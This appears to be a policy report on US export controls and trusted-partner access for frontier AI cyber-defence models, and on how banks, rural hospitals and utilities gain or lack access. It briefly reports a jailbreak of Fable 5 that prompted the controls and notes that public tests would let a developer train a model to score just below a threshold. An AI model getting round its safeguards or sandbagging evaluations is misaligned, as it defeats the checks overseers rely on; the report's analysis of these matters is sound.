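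Most of them doubted that it could do all this. Coordinating scans works only among those who take part, and researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like. Moussouris thought a more realistic goal was to stop government agencies from duplicating each other's scans. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thought the worry about false reports was a bit outdated because organisations had become much better at telling real flaws from invented ones.

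Telling people about a flaw and what to do about it was the least technical idea and had the most support. The government knows which industries foreign spies and criminal gangs are targeting, so it can help developers decide what to fix first. It can also advise a utility that cannot patch an old control system on how to protect it another way. The institutions named in the order lack this sort of help, which is free to them and takes only the time to read a warning and act on it.

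Money and staff are the main obstacles. Moussouris says CERT/CC lacks the funding for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. VINCE also becomes a more attractive target as it collects reports of unpatched flaws, because a spy who broke in would get many of them at once.

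The experts also criticised the choice of the Treasury to lead. Large banks were among the first to use Mythos, which partly explains the choice, but researchers and software makers have worked with CERT/CC and CISA for years and have no such relationship with the Treasury. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for Gold Eagle and would have preferred to rebuild CISA. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and Chainguard had all started their own coordination projects.

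Gold Eagle's results are hard to judge. The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking vulnerabilities, but gave no count of reports or patches. Moussouris wanted the government to record a baseline straight away, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". In early September Wiley still described Gold Eagle as ramping up. The firm also warned that a 2015 law protecting companies that share threat information with the government was due to expire on 30 September, and advised participants to check whether they would be covered.

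### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It placed export controls on Claude Fable 5, which had been generally available for three days, and on Mythos 5, the version for vetted defenders, which had fewer safeguards. The controls covered every destination outside the United States and every foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

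Anthropic could in principle keep serving Americans, but the controls took effect at once and, as the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, presumably including the older Mythos Preview, so Glasswing partners did not have to stop work altogether.

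Accounts of the reason for the order differ somewhat. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the letter gave no specific details, and attributed the order to a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic later identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner (MLex, 2026). The two explanations are compatible, since foreign intelligence services would have more use for a model whose safeguards they could get around.

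Anthropic thought the jailbreak was trivial. The company said the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The demonstration had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to recall a model over a narrow jailbreak, new releases would more or less stop.

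If that description is accurate, the order denied attackers very little and took a useful tool away from defenders. But the description is Anthropic's own, and the government had given the company only verbal evidence. The government also had some reason to be nervous, since Anthropic had released Fable 5 a week after writing that its safeguards were not yet strong enough. However, the government had helped test those safeguards before the launch, so its early access had not prevented a sudden recall.

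Many security specialists sided with Anthropic. By 15 June, more than 50 had signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to Virginia Business' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic’s security models* (2026). Cybersecurity News (2026) later reported that more than 100 researchers had objected, saying the ban was hindering legitimate defensive work.

The legal basis for the Commerce Department's action also raised questions. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter of 18 June, describes the action as a licence requirement on the public distribution of an AI model under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and as a significant new use of that power. So within two weeks of an executive order that disclaimed licensing, one company needed a licence to distribute its newest models. The order and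 the requirement are legally consistent, but another developer deciding whether to join the voluntary scheme would have noticed both.

### The hundred organisations

On 26 June Lutnick lifted part of the ban. According to the security newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), he wrote in a letter that there were now enough safeguards "to permit certain trusted partners to access the Claude Mythos 5 Model". The letter did not mention Fable 5, which stayed offline.

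The often-cited figure of about 100 organisations comes from this release. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* put the number at more than 100 US institutions, and Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) put it at around 100. The figure applies to Mythos 5 in the last days of June. It does not include the customers who received OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that week or the trusted partners chosen under Executive Order 14409.

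Lutnick approved the hundred or so organisations under export-control law, after the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had looked at the safeguards. The executive order also uses the phrase "trusted partners", but its procedure for choosing them did not exist yet, because agencies had until 1 August to design it. The NSA, which has the central role in the executive order, did not have to make any finding about the model.

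It is unclear who drew up the list. Anthropic referred to an "approved set of providers" and described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. That could include a hospital or a water utility, but the list was not public, so outsiders could not check. Glasswing had about 200 members by then, in more than 15 countries. Even if every organisation on the list was already a member, about half the programme was left waiting, including all the foreign organisations.

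### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a similar stage without a legal order. At the government's request, OpenAI first released the model only to a limited group, on 26 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the recipients as vetted partners, and the Winnipeg Free Press described them as customers approved by the Trump administration. Neither description gives the number of recipients or explains what kind of organisation qualified, so they don't show whether any small institution was included.

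OpenAI could in theory have refused. But two weeks before the release, the government had forced OpenAI's main competitor to shut down two products, which must have made refusal look risky. The restriction was temporary, and by August ordinary users had GPT-5.6 as well.

The following table sets out the order of events.

| Date | Model | What the government did | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
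| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Imposed export controls | No customers |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | Allowed access for certain trusted partners | About 100 US organisations |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to limit the release | Customers the administration had approved |
| 30 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lifted the export controls | From 1 July, everyone for Fable 5; vetted US organisations for Mythos 5, with more to follow |

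### The terms of Anthropic's return

Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. According to Cybersecurity News, the letter cited commitments from Anthropic and the Bureau of Industry and Security's reassessment of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. Anthropic had committed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of either model, and work with the government on how to release its current and future models.

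The commitment on future models probably matters most. Under the executive order, a developer may choose whether to involve the government before a release. Anthropic had promised to involve the government to get its products back online. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

Access to Mythos 5 also did not return to what it had been when the controls ended. Anthropic said that it would "coordinate with the government" to extend access to its other Glasswing partners at home and abroad, so the government kept a say in who got the model after its legal restriction had ended. By October this had become routine for the widest level of access, the Specialized Access tier, where Anthropic and the government review each new application together. This looks much like the joint choice in the executive order,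 though it is unclear whether it falls under the same framework.

The Congressional Research Service suggested in July that Congress might look at how the suspension would affect companies' willingness to comply with the order. It could lead some developers to cooperate to avoid Anthropic's experience, but it could also make others less willing, because Anthropic had worked with the government before the launch and faced the suspension anyway.

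### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, which should explain how developers ask for a decision, how the government protects a model shared with it, and how the two sides choose trusted partners. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials briefed invited companies on it.

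Even the largest developers seem to have had limited notice. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor was told that they and Meta had not seen details of the final framework before the meeting. Nvidia staff also took part in the discussions. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies without an invitation learned nothing and that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, also reported that only a select group of companies would know the details.

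The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by mid-October. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

The executive order neither requires the government to publish the framework nor makes it secret, though it does classify the tests. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily share a document widely just because it was unclassified.

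Officials also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause left outsiders with fewer ways to judge whether a model was dangerous enough to justify holding it back.

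### Who objects to the secrecy

Developers outside the meeting had the most immediate complaint, because a small AI company might have to decide whether to join the scheme without having read its terms. It also could not plan a release without knowing whether its model would be covered. Nolan (2026) reported that critics feared Washington was quietly deciding which companies would get a head start.

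Organisations hoping to become trusted partners are in a similar position. A regional hospital group seeking early access would not know whether to apply to the developer or the government, what evidence to prepare, or whether it stood any chance. A global bank can have its lobbyists ask. Unpublished criteria therefore tend to favour the same large institutions as the maturity rule does, even if the criteria are fair.

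The critics come from different political directions. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn which companies were covered, what criteria the government used, or who the trusted partners were. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions* on the legal site Lawfare, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and asked which models it covered, who had access to the framework, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Federation of American Scientists argued more broadly, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), that people should not have to accept AI's most consequential outputs on "institutional faith" alone.

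In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law would place more formal limits on developers than the voluntary order does, but would also limit the government.

### What needs to be secret

The government has good reasons to take part. A developer has a commercial interest in giving its best customers early access, and it knows little about which pipelines or hospitals foreign hackers are currently studying. The NSA and CISA know more. A government can also protect a small town's water supply even when nobody would profit from it. The order's list of rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities suggests that somebody in the administration had thought about this.

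Secrecy about the tests is also easy to defend. If the questions were public, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worry the NSA. The order promises to protect developers' intellectual property. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies may face closer questions about how they build and train their models, and few would answer if competitors could read the replies.

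Whether to publish the names of trusted partners is a harder question, because a full list might show attackers whom to steal access from. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both named some of their first participants in April. The government could at least publish the number of partners in each sector and how many are small, which would be of almost no use to attackers.

None of these reasons applies to the selection criteria. The danger is in the model, and publishing who may apply for it does not make it easier to steal. Publishing a rule that partners must run an essential service, pass a background check and have someone on duty to supervise the model would not help a foreign spy, but a hospital would learn from it what to work on. By October Anthropic had published roughly this kind of list for its Cyber Verification Program.

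Time limits would be useful in two places. The first is the period when only trusted partners have the model, when organisations without access are at the greatest disadvantage. The order limits government access to 30 days but sets no limit on this period. The second is emergency export controls. The controls of 12 June took effect without warning and lasted 18 days. Lutnick could have been right to act that fast, if the evidence was worse than Anthropic believed. But a short emergency suspension that lapses unless officials explain their reasons would allow the same speed, and customers would know roughly when to expect an answer.

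An appeal is harder to design when some of the evidence is classified. The government could still give a rejected organisation a general reason and have a different official review the decision. This would take little effort for a trusted-partner application, where the usual problem is probably a missing security control or a shortage of places. A developer contesting a suspension needs a stronger process, because it may have to answer a technical claim that it has only heard described in a call or meeting. Anthropic could at least test the alleged jailbreak itself and argue its case to Commerce officials, but a hospital that had lost access because of the same letter could take its case only to Anthropic.

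## Large and small banks in the United States

JPMorganChase was the only bank among Project Glasswing's launch partners, but other large US banks soon had Claude Mythos Preview as well. Executives at Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) confirmed on their spring earnings calls that their banks had the model, according to S&P Global (2026). BNY held its call on 16 April, nine days after the launch. The evidence for Bank of America and Citigroup is weaker because it comes from press reports. American Banker's *'Knock on wood'* describes them only as "reportedly experimenting with or examining" the model.

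| Bank | When its access became known | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorganChase | 7 April | Anthropic, which named it as a launch partner |
| BNY, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley | Spring earnings calls | The banks' own executives |
| Bank of America, Citigroup | By 13 May | Press reports |
| Fifth Third | 10 June | Its chief financial officer |

Nobody has explained how the five banks in the middle rows joined Anthropic's programme. They may have been among the forty-odd organisations that Anthropic admitted in April without naming them, or they may have joined a little later. All five and JPMorganChase had also signed up to OpenAI's Trusted Access by 16 April, so the same six banks were in both programmes.

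Fifth Third, a regional bank, gave more detail about how it got access. Its chief financial officer, Bryan Preston, told an investor conference that the bank had received an invitation and gained access within the past several weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026). Preston attributed the invitation to the bank's role in payments. It handles a large volume of payrolls, does some processing for US Customs, and works on Direct Express, the Treasury's prepaid card for federal benefits. That would fit Anthropic's interest in systems whose failure would affect many people. But Preston prefaced his explanation with "we think", so even the bank was apparently guessing at why Anthropic chose it.

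No community bank, meaning a small lender that mostly serves one area, appears among the publicly known recipients.

### What the large banks found

The large banks have published almost nothing about their findings. The best account comes from anonymous sources in Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026). One said Mythos was uncovering several hundred to thousands of vulnerabilities ranked low to moderate, though it is unclear whether that was per bank or in total.

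A bank with a long list of flaws normally repairs the severe ones first and may leave the rest for weeks. Several sources said Mythos was expert at chaining, or combining lesser flaws into a serious attack. Suppose one flaw reveals the names of a bank's internal servers, and another lets any employee's account read a settings file that contains a password. Neither looks urgent, but together they could let an intruder move from a clerk's computer to the payment system. If a model can find such chains easily, rating each flaw separately is a poor guide to which repairs can wait.

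The banks responded by patching within days some flaws that they might previously have left for weeks. They also came under pressure to upgrade old software that its makers would soon stop supporting. This work may force banks to take systems offline more often, though one source said they would try to minimize disruption.

Using the model well also took work. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told Reuters that the company's team spent a whole weekend working out how to use Mythos before starting to look for flaws. In *Anthropic's Mythos*, Kutler and Weldon (2026) report that Allison Sagraves, a former chief data officer of M&T Bank, said most institutions had no way to sort so many findings and nobody clearly responsible for how quickly a flaw gets fixed. A bank with two IT employees would have even more trouble handling them.

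Reuters' account is plausible, but it mostly describes effort and gives no count of completed repairs.

### How a community bank's technology differs

A community bank buys most of its technology. The most important part is the core banking system, which keeps a record of every account, posts deposits and payments, and calculates interest. When a customer buys groceries with a debit card, a card processor checks the request against the account, the core system records the payment, and the customer sees it in the bank's app. The processor, the core system and the app may all come from one supplier. Jack Henry, which sells to many small banks, won 58 new core customers in the year to June 2026, and 59 percent of them also took its digital banking and card products, according to Benzinga's *Jack Henry & Associates Q4 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*.

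Like the rural hospital, such a bank has little code of its own for Mythos to scan, and only the supplier can repair the core system. The supplier's access to Mythos therefore matters more than the bank's for this part of a small bank's security.

The bank still has a firewall, staff computers, email and remote logins, and a model could help check how it has set these up. An attacker who steals a clerk's password may not need a flaw in the core system.

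How much patching a bank must do also depends on who runs the computers. Some banks keep the core system on their own machines and have to install each patch themselves. Others use it on the supplier's machines, where the supplier can install patches for them. Jack Henry told investors in August that 79 percent of its core customers were using its private cloud. Those banks could receive a patch without doing anything, while the rest probably have more to do themselves.

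Reuters' sources gave cost as one reason small banks did not use Mythos, which was five times as expensive as Anthropic's best widely available model at the time. But in May money alone would not have got a small bank access, and the price has since fallen sharply. One source also said small banks lacked the processing power. This is puzzling, because the model runs on Anthropic's or a cloud company's computers. The source may have meant that small banks lack the staff and systems to deal with the results, which is a more lasting problem than cost.

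### Which banking software suppliers had access

Three companies lead the US market for core banking systems. FIS mainly serves large and midsized banks, Jack Henry mainly serves small ones, and Fiserv serves some of the larger banks and many small ones, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Market Structure of Core Banking Services Providers*. By August all three had said publicly that they belonged to an early access programme, though not all to the same one. FIS describes its use of Mythos 5 in *Securing the future of financial infrastructure*, and Fiserv (2026) announced in a press release that it belonged to OpenAI's programme.

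| Supplier | Programme | Membership public by | What it has said about results |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIS | Project Glasswing | July | The scans have "already surfaced findings"; no count |
| Fiserv | OpenAI's Trusted Access | May | Nothing specific |
| Jack Henry | Project Glasswing | August | Nothing specific |

FIS said in July that it runs core banking for thousands of institutions. One repair there could therefore protect a great many customers. FIS promised to fix what it found and to share insights with the industry. Wong (2026) reported in *FIS rolls out monthly security patches as Mythos exposes hidden flaws* that the company introduced monthly security patches in November and was more than doubling its spending on cybersecurity. This is the clearest public sign that a supplier's access to Mythos changed what its customers receive, but it doesn't show how many customers have installed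 the patches. Large banks were repairing some of their own flaws within a few days, so a monthly schedule is slow by comparison, although FIS can presumably send out urgent fixes sooner.

Jack Henry's membership probably matters most to community banks, but its chief executive, Greg Adelson, mentioned it in only one sentence of the August call and gave no figures. Its finance chief warned that cyber and infrastructure investments related to frontier models would reduce profit margins. The company is also building an AI security platform for banks and credit unions with Google Cloud (Jack Henry, 2026).

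Adelson said Jack Henry had been warning customers about frontier models and the expense of running them, and that this was helping to persuade larger institutions to move to its private cloud. Jack Henry profits from that advice, but it is probably right for a bank with few IT staff. Moving also concentrates risk, because a serious flaw at one supplier can expose all the banks it hosts.

Fiserv did not say in its release which level of Trusted Access it had, and there is no public sign that it joined Glasswing. Fiserv's customers aren't necessarily worse off, because by May approved defenders could use GPT-5.5, which nearly matched Mythos Preview, with fewer blocks.

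Suppliers of other financial software also had access. Kutler and Weldon report that Broadridge, which serves much of the financial sector, joined Glasswing in June. Wolak (2026) reports in *ICE execs detail AI cybersecurity efforts through Project Glasswing* that the mortgage software supplier ICE was using Mythos through the programme by June. So a small bank that never used the model might benefit from it through several suppliers.

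### When the supplier is slow

A small bank has little leverage over a slow supplier. The Kansas City Fed's *Core Banking Systems and Options for Modernization* notes criticism that the main core suppliers give smaller institutions too little service and respond to them poorly. Adelson said a bank that switches core suppliers usually goes live 15 to 24 months after signing, depending partly on how long its old contract has left to run. If Anthropic's forecast was right, a bank that started looking for a better supplier in June would probably still have been waiting to switch when other companies' models caught up with Mythos.

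Some credit unions, which are lenders owned by their members, have sued Fiserv over alleged security lapses. Strozniak (2026), in *List of CUs Suing Fiserv for Alleged Security Lapses Grows by Three*, described the cases in March, before Glasswing began. One of the credit unions, Self-Help, asked a federal judge for a temporary order requiring Fiserv to secure its systems and prevent unauthorised access. The judge refused, without ruling on Fiserv's request to dismiss the case. Fiserv argued that Self-Help had not alleged any actual breach and had invented a crisis to avoid paying the fees for leaving its contract.

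The allegations are unproven, and Fiserv may be right about them. But a customer that suspects a weakness and cannot inspect the code will struggle to prove it before an attack. *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026) reports that community bank executives called in August for regulatory standards that account for the added risk of relying on suppliers.

### Whether large banks' findings reach small ones

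Reuters' sources said in May that the larger banks were telling smaller ones about their findings so the smaller banks could prepare their systems. The article did not name a bank that had received a warning or describe anything a small bank had fixed as a result of one. The sources were familiar with the work at the large banks, which have an interest in appearing helpful.

A warning about a flaw in JPMorganChase's own payment software is of no direct use to a bank in Iowa that runs different software. If both banks use the flawed product, the warning is relevant, but the bank that finds the flaw should normally tell the product's maker first and keep quiet until there is a patch. By then the small bank can learn about it from the maker. Large banks can help small ones most by giving advice, such as which ageing products to replace first, which minor flaws tend to combine into serious ones,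 and how to sort a list of a thousand findings.

Anthropic's confidentiality agreements were an early obstacle to sharing. After the company loosened them in mid-May, partners could pass Mythos findings to community and regional banks outside Glasswing, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*, though they were not required to. Reuters had reported the sharing a few days before the change, so the first warnings were probably fairly general.

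Banks still have reasons not to share lists of unrepaired flaws. Attackers could use a leaked list, and every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. A bank may also not want its competitors to know how weak its systems are.

Banks also face some legal risk. Thomas Vartanian, who runs the Financial Technology & Cybersecurity Center, told Kutler and Weldon that banks would have to determine whether the legal standard of care requires them to use Mythos or something similar. If a bank is attacked through a flaw it had already described to others, customers could use that description against it in court. A small bank that received a warning and did nothing might be in the same position. American Banker's *Why Anthropic met with bank CEOs about AI security risks* quotes a similar view, that the government's April briefing for the largest banks put on record that their chief executives had been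 told.

Alenka Grealish, an analyst at the research firm Celent, countered that security is like a shared utility, on which competitors have to work together. Banks already do this to some extent through FS-ISAC, the finance sector's information-sharing centre, which is the obvious channel for findings from Mythos. FS-ISAC's *AI Risk* page offers guidance on frontier models and technical advice that firms can adapt to their size.

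FS-ISAC's *EWS* (2026) describes a webinar on lessons from Glasswing, advertised in August, four months after Mythos came into use. The presenter was the Eclipse Foundation, a European open-source organisation that had used Mythos to scan a large code base with a small team of security experts. The webinar would probably have been more useful to a supplier or a bank that writes software than to a community bank with no code of its own.

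Visa, which joined Glasswing to test its own defences, has also released its AI-powered cyber defence system as open source, so other firms can inspect and adapt the code. The software is free, but a bank needs someone who knows how to run it.

Small banks seem to be counting on these channels. In *A Call to Action With Mythos in View*, a paper from the financial industry association ProSight, some community bank leaders said they expected trade bodies and larger banks to spot trouble first, like "canaries in the coal mine". There is no public example so far of a small bank finding or fixing a flaw because of a large bank's warning, but banks rarely discuss such things, so there may well be some. FS-ISAC could find out by asking its smaller members which alerts they had acted on, and could publish the totals without naming anyone.

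### What small banks and the Federal Reserve wanted

In April the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the largest banks to discuss Mythos. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, praised the meeting in a speech later that month, but said that banks of all sizes "have expressed concern about access to the Mythos model". In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026) also acknowledged that smaller banks may lack the resources of larger ones.

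Bowman offered lighter supervision, so that a small bank would not avoid a useful tool for fear of its examiners, but the Fed does not decide who gets Mythos. The Fed and two other regulators had just clarified that their guidance on checking financial models does not apply to generative AI or AI agents. They were also simplifying their guidance, which Bowman called vague, on how banks should manage the risks of outside suppliers.

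Simpler guidance would help a bank that wants to buy an AI security product but worries about the paperwork. It would do less for a bank worried about its core supplier, and it could weaken the checks that banks make now. The executives in Ni's article wanted standards that reflect the added risk. Regulators could meet both aims by asking less of small banks and more of the suppliers, which can afford the work and know the code.

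Starting in April, the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), which lobbies for small banks, approached members of Glasswing, the Treasury and the White House, and set up a task force and advisory group of nearly 100 bankers from 39 states. By June it had published a guide to AI security for its members, covering how to check suppliers more thoroughly and how to update and test plans for responding to an attack. For a bank that buys its software, the guide was probably more immediately useful than a place in Glasswing.

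ICBA also led a joint plan with other industries, the Secure & AI-Ready America Action Plan, which asked the federal government to act on AI-related cyber risks and widen access to defensive tools for critical infrastructure. ICBA's main requests were effective AI-driven cybersecurity, modern security operations, a workforce trained to use AI, and a voluntary clearinghouse run with AI companies and infrastructure operators. It also wanted rules in proportion to a bank's size and risk, and raised this in a letter to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of senior US regulators.

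The June executive order named community banks and set up a clearinghouse. ICBA said the order had adopted elements of its plan, but it expressed only hope that this would lead to "equitable access" to federal help. Its members still had no promise of access to a model, and by autumn ICBA had turned to a developer.

### The alliance with OpenAI

In October ICBA and OpenAI announced an alliance to give community banks cybersecurity tools and support. According to Bacudo (2026), in *OpenAI & ICBA ally to boost community bank cyber defences*, eligible members can "explore" subsidised access through Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, OpenAI's $1 billion programme, subject to OpenAI's requirements. The report does not state the discount, the number of places or a target for how many banks will take part.

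The promises about training are firmer. OpenAI's experts will teach ICBA members, and banks will show each other how they use AI in a series of online or in-person sessions. Members can also share their experiences in an AI group on ICBA's online network. The network has more than 8,000 community bankers, but that figure doesn't indicate how many will use Daybreak.

Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said a bank's defences "shouldn't depend on the size of its technology budget". A subsidy helps reduce that dependence, but the training may be more useful to a bank without security staff.

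A community bank could use Daybreak in several ways without having any source code. If someone logs in to an employee's account from abroad at three in the morning, the bank's IT officer could give the model the relevant records and ask what else the account had accessed. The officer could also ask which of the month's patches to install first. Testing the core system for weaknesses would be harder, because the bank would need permission from the supplier that runs it.

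OpenAI had been meeting community banks and other small defenders before the alliance to learn about their work and help them use its tools. But the announcement did not name a bank that was using Daybreak through the alliance, and there has been no public sign of one since. It is still early, but OpenAI wants organisations to use up the $1 billion by about the start of March 2027. A bank that applied on the day of the announcement would have had a little over four months to win approval, train someone and, before sharing any customer data, vet OpenAI as a new supplier.

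## Rural hospitals, water utilities and local government

Community banks have suppliers in the early access programmes and a trade association that could negotiate with OpenAI. Rural hospitals and small water utilities need similar help but often have less money and fewer staff. Half of US rural hospitals were losing money in early 2024, according to *The rural hospital cybersecurity landscape* (Burchfield, Clark and Kreofsky, 2025), a paper for Microsoft. Security firms working with Microsoft had assessed more than 250 rural hospitals by February 2025. Only 43 percent passed the checks on scanning for known flaws and installing patches on time. Only 29 percent properly separated ordinary accounts from administrator accounts, so at many of the others a thief with one employee's password might be able to change settings across the network.

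These hospitals signed up for a free assessment, so they may not be typical, but hospitals that were too busy to sign up are probably not in better shape.

The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, and 91 percent serve fewer than 10,000 people. Most of these small systems have no security chief, no monitoring centre and no budget for either, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) reported that many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security staff.

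### What ransomware does to a rural hospital

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation out of its systems until it pays. The National Rural Health Association's *Rural Cybersecurity* (2026), an advocacy leaflet, lists three common effects of ransomware attacks on rural hospitals: system downtime (81 percent), delayed or cancelled care (42 percent) and diverted ambulances (33 percent). Judging by the wording, these percentages seem to apply only to attacks that disrupted a hospital's work.

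The figures match those in *Understanding the Rise of Ransomware Attacks on Rural Hospitals* (Neprash, McGlave and Rydberg, 2024), which reports them for all the attacks in its sample. The researchers combined commercial threat data, press coverage and breach reports to the federal health department, and found 160 hospitals hit by ransomware between 2016 and 2021, 43 of them rural.

| Effect of the attack | Rural hospitals (43) | Urban hospitals (117) |
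|---|---|---|
| Any disruption | 84% | 83% |
| System downtime | 81% | 80% |
| Delayed or cancelled care | 42% | 52% |
| Diverted ambulances | 33% | 32% |

Of the 43 rural hospitals, 36 had some disruption, 35 lost electronic systems, 18 delayed care and 14 diverted ambulances. The last three figures would be about 97, 50 and 39 percent of the disruptive attacks, so a reader who thinks the leaflet's percentages cover only those attacks will underestimate the damage. The sample is small and leaves out attacks that failed or went unreported.

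A related study, *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024), used billing records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, to measure the effects of attacks. In the first week of an attack, admissions at rural hospitals fell by 14.7 percent and outpatient visits by 35.3 percent. Admissions recovered within two to three weeks. Urban hospitals had comparable losses, but the nearest hospital not under attack was four to seven times as far away for rural hospitals as for urban ones.

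Ransomware attacks also endanger patients who are already in the hospital. Paubox's *Study ties hospital ransomware to 38% mortality increase* describes a February 2026 paper by Neprash, McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay, which found that deaths among patients admitted before an attack began rose by 34 to 38 percent. The comparison group was hospitals attacked at least five weeks later, which should resemble the victims more closely than hospitals in general do. The result covers both urban and rural hospitals.

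Ransomware disrupted clinical work at Sky Lakes Medical Center, a 90-bed hospital in southern Oregon, for 28 days in 2020. The nearest other hospital was 72 miles away. Staff used 60,000 sheets of paper, and entering those records into the computers afterwards took six months, even with extra help. Sky Lakes refused to pay the ransom. It had to rebuild or replace 2,500 computers, and spent $10 million.

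Attackers do not seem to have favoured poor hospitals so far. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* found that hospitals attacked between 2016 and 2021 had average net operating revenue of $361 million, compared with $222 million for other hospitals. Criminals may prefer victims who can afford a large ransom. AI could put poorer hospitals at greater risk by lowering the cost of an attack, which would make smaller ransoms worth pursuing.

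Errol Weiss, chief security officer of Health-ISAC, the health sector's information sharing centre, also expects attacks that disrupt several hospitals at once to become more likely, according to Health-ISAC's *Mythos and Like AI Tools Raise Stakes for Healthcare Cyber*. Such attacks would be worse for rural patients than existing studies suggest, because those patients already have to travel far to the nearest working hospital.

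### Health organisations in Project Glasswing

Before Anthropic's June expansion, technology chiefs at large hospital groups were asking to join the programme. "Healthcare systems need to be at the table," Sha Edathumparampil of Baptist Health South Florida told Becker's Hospital Review in *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos*. Edathumparampil wanted AI developers to include both hospital groups and the companies that write their software. Others focused on preparing for patches. Jefferson Health in Philadelphia was arranging to install them the same day, and UNC Health in North Carolina was coordinating with suppliers that were preparing updates based on their work with the new models.

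The expansion added health organisations, which Anthropic did not name. Cybersecurity Dive said the new members included infrastructure operators in healthcare, power and water, which suggests that at least some were not just suppliers. The healthcare operators were probably very large hospital groups, given Anthropic's focus on widely used code.

No rural hospital has publicly reported using Mythos or one of OpenAI's restricted Cyber models. Some may have used them without public knowledge, since the membership lists are secret and hospitals seldom disclose how they protect themselves.

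A large hospital group's membership could still help rural patients. According to Microsoft's paper, only about 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 rural hospitals are independent. The rest belong to larger networks, which often run the same technology at all their sites. If one of these networks used Mythos to check its shared systems, its smallest hospitals would benefit too. Independent hospitals would benefit only from fixes to products they also use.

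### Microsoft's and Google's programmes for rural hospitals

The best-documented help for rural hospitals is a Microsoft program that began in June 2024, almost two years before Glasswing, and does not depend on a restricted model. Microsoft offers every US rural hospital a free security assessment by an outside firm, along with training for staff. Certain types of independent hospitals also get discounts of up to 75 percent on some products.

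Take-up of the free cybersecurity help from Microsoft and Google was slow at first. By early September 2024, about 350 of 1,800 small and rural hospitals had used it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Few rural hospitals are using free cybersecurity help, White House says*. By February 2025, more than 550 had registered with Microsoft's programme and more than 375 were taking part in assessments. The National Rural Health Association's *700 rural hospitals and counting* (2025) reported that the programme had passed 700 hospitals by December 2025. That was about a third of all rural hospitals, eighteen months after launch.

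Because an assessment only identifies a hospital's problems, Microsoft and one of its partners gave 12 hospitals direct help fixing them. The head of information systems at Greenwood Leflore, a public hospital in Mississippi, said that without this help it would have taken at least 18 to 24 months just to start on the most serious risks. Lakewood Health System, in a Minnesota town of about 3,000 people, installed the tools it needed in 10 to 12 weeks instead of the expected six to eight months.

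Lakewood also has a before-and-after measurement, which almost none of the early access programmes can offer for a small institution. With ordinary tools and people to install them, it raised its "secure score", which rates a hospital's policies, practices and security tools, from 19.5 in September 2024 to 47 that December. The score measures preparation rather than attacks prevented, and Microsoft chose which cases to publish.

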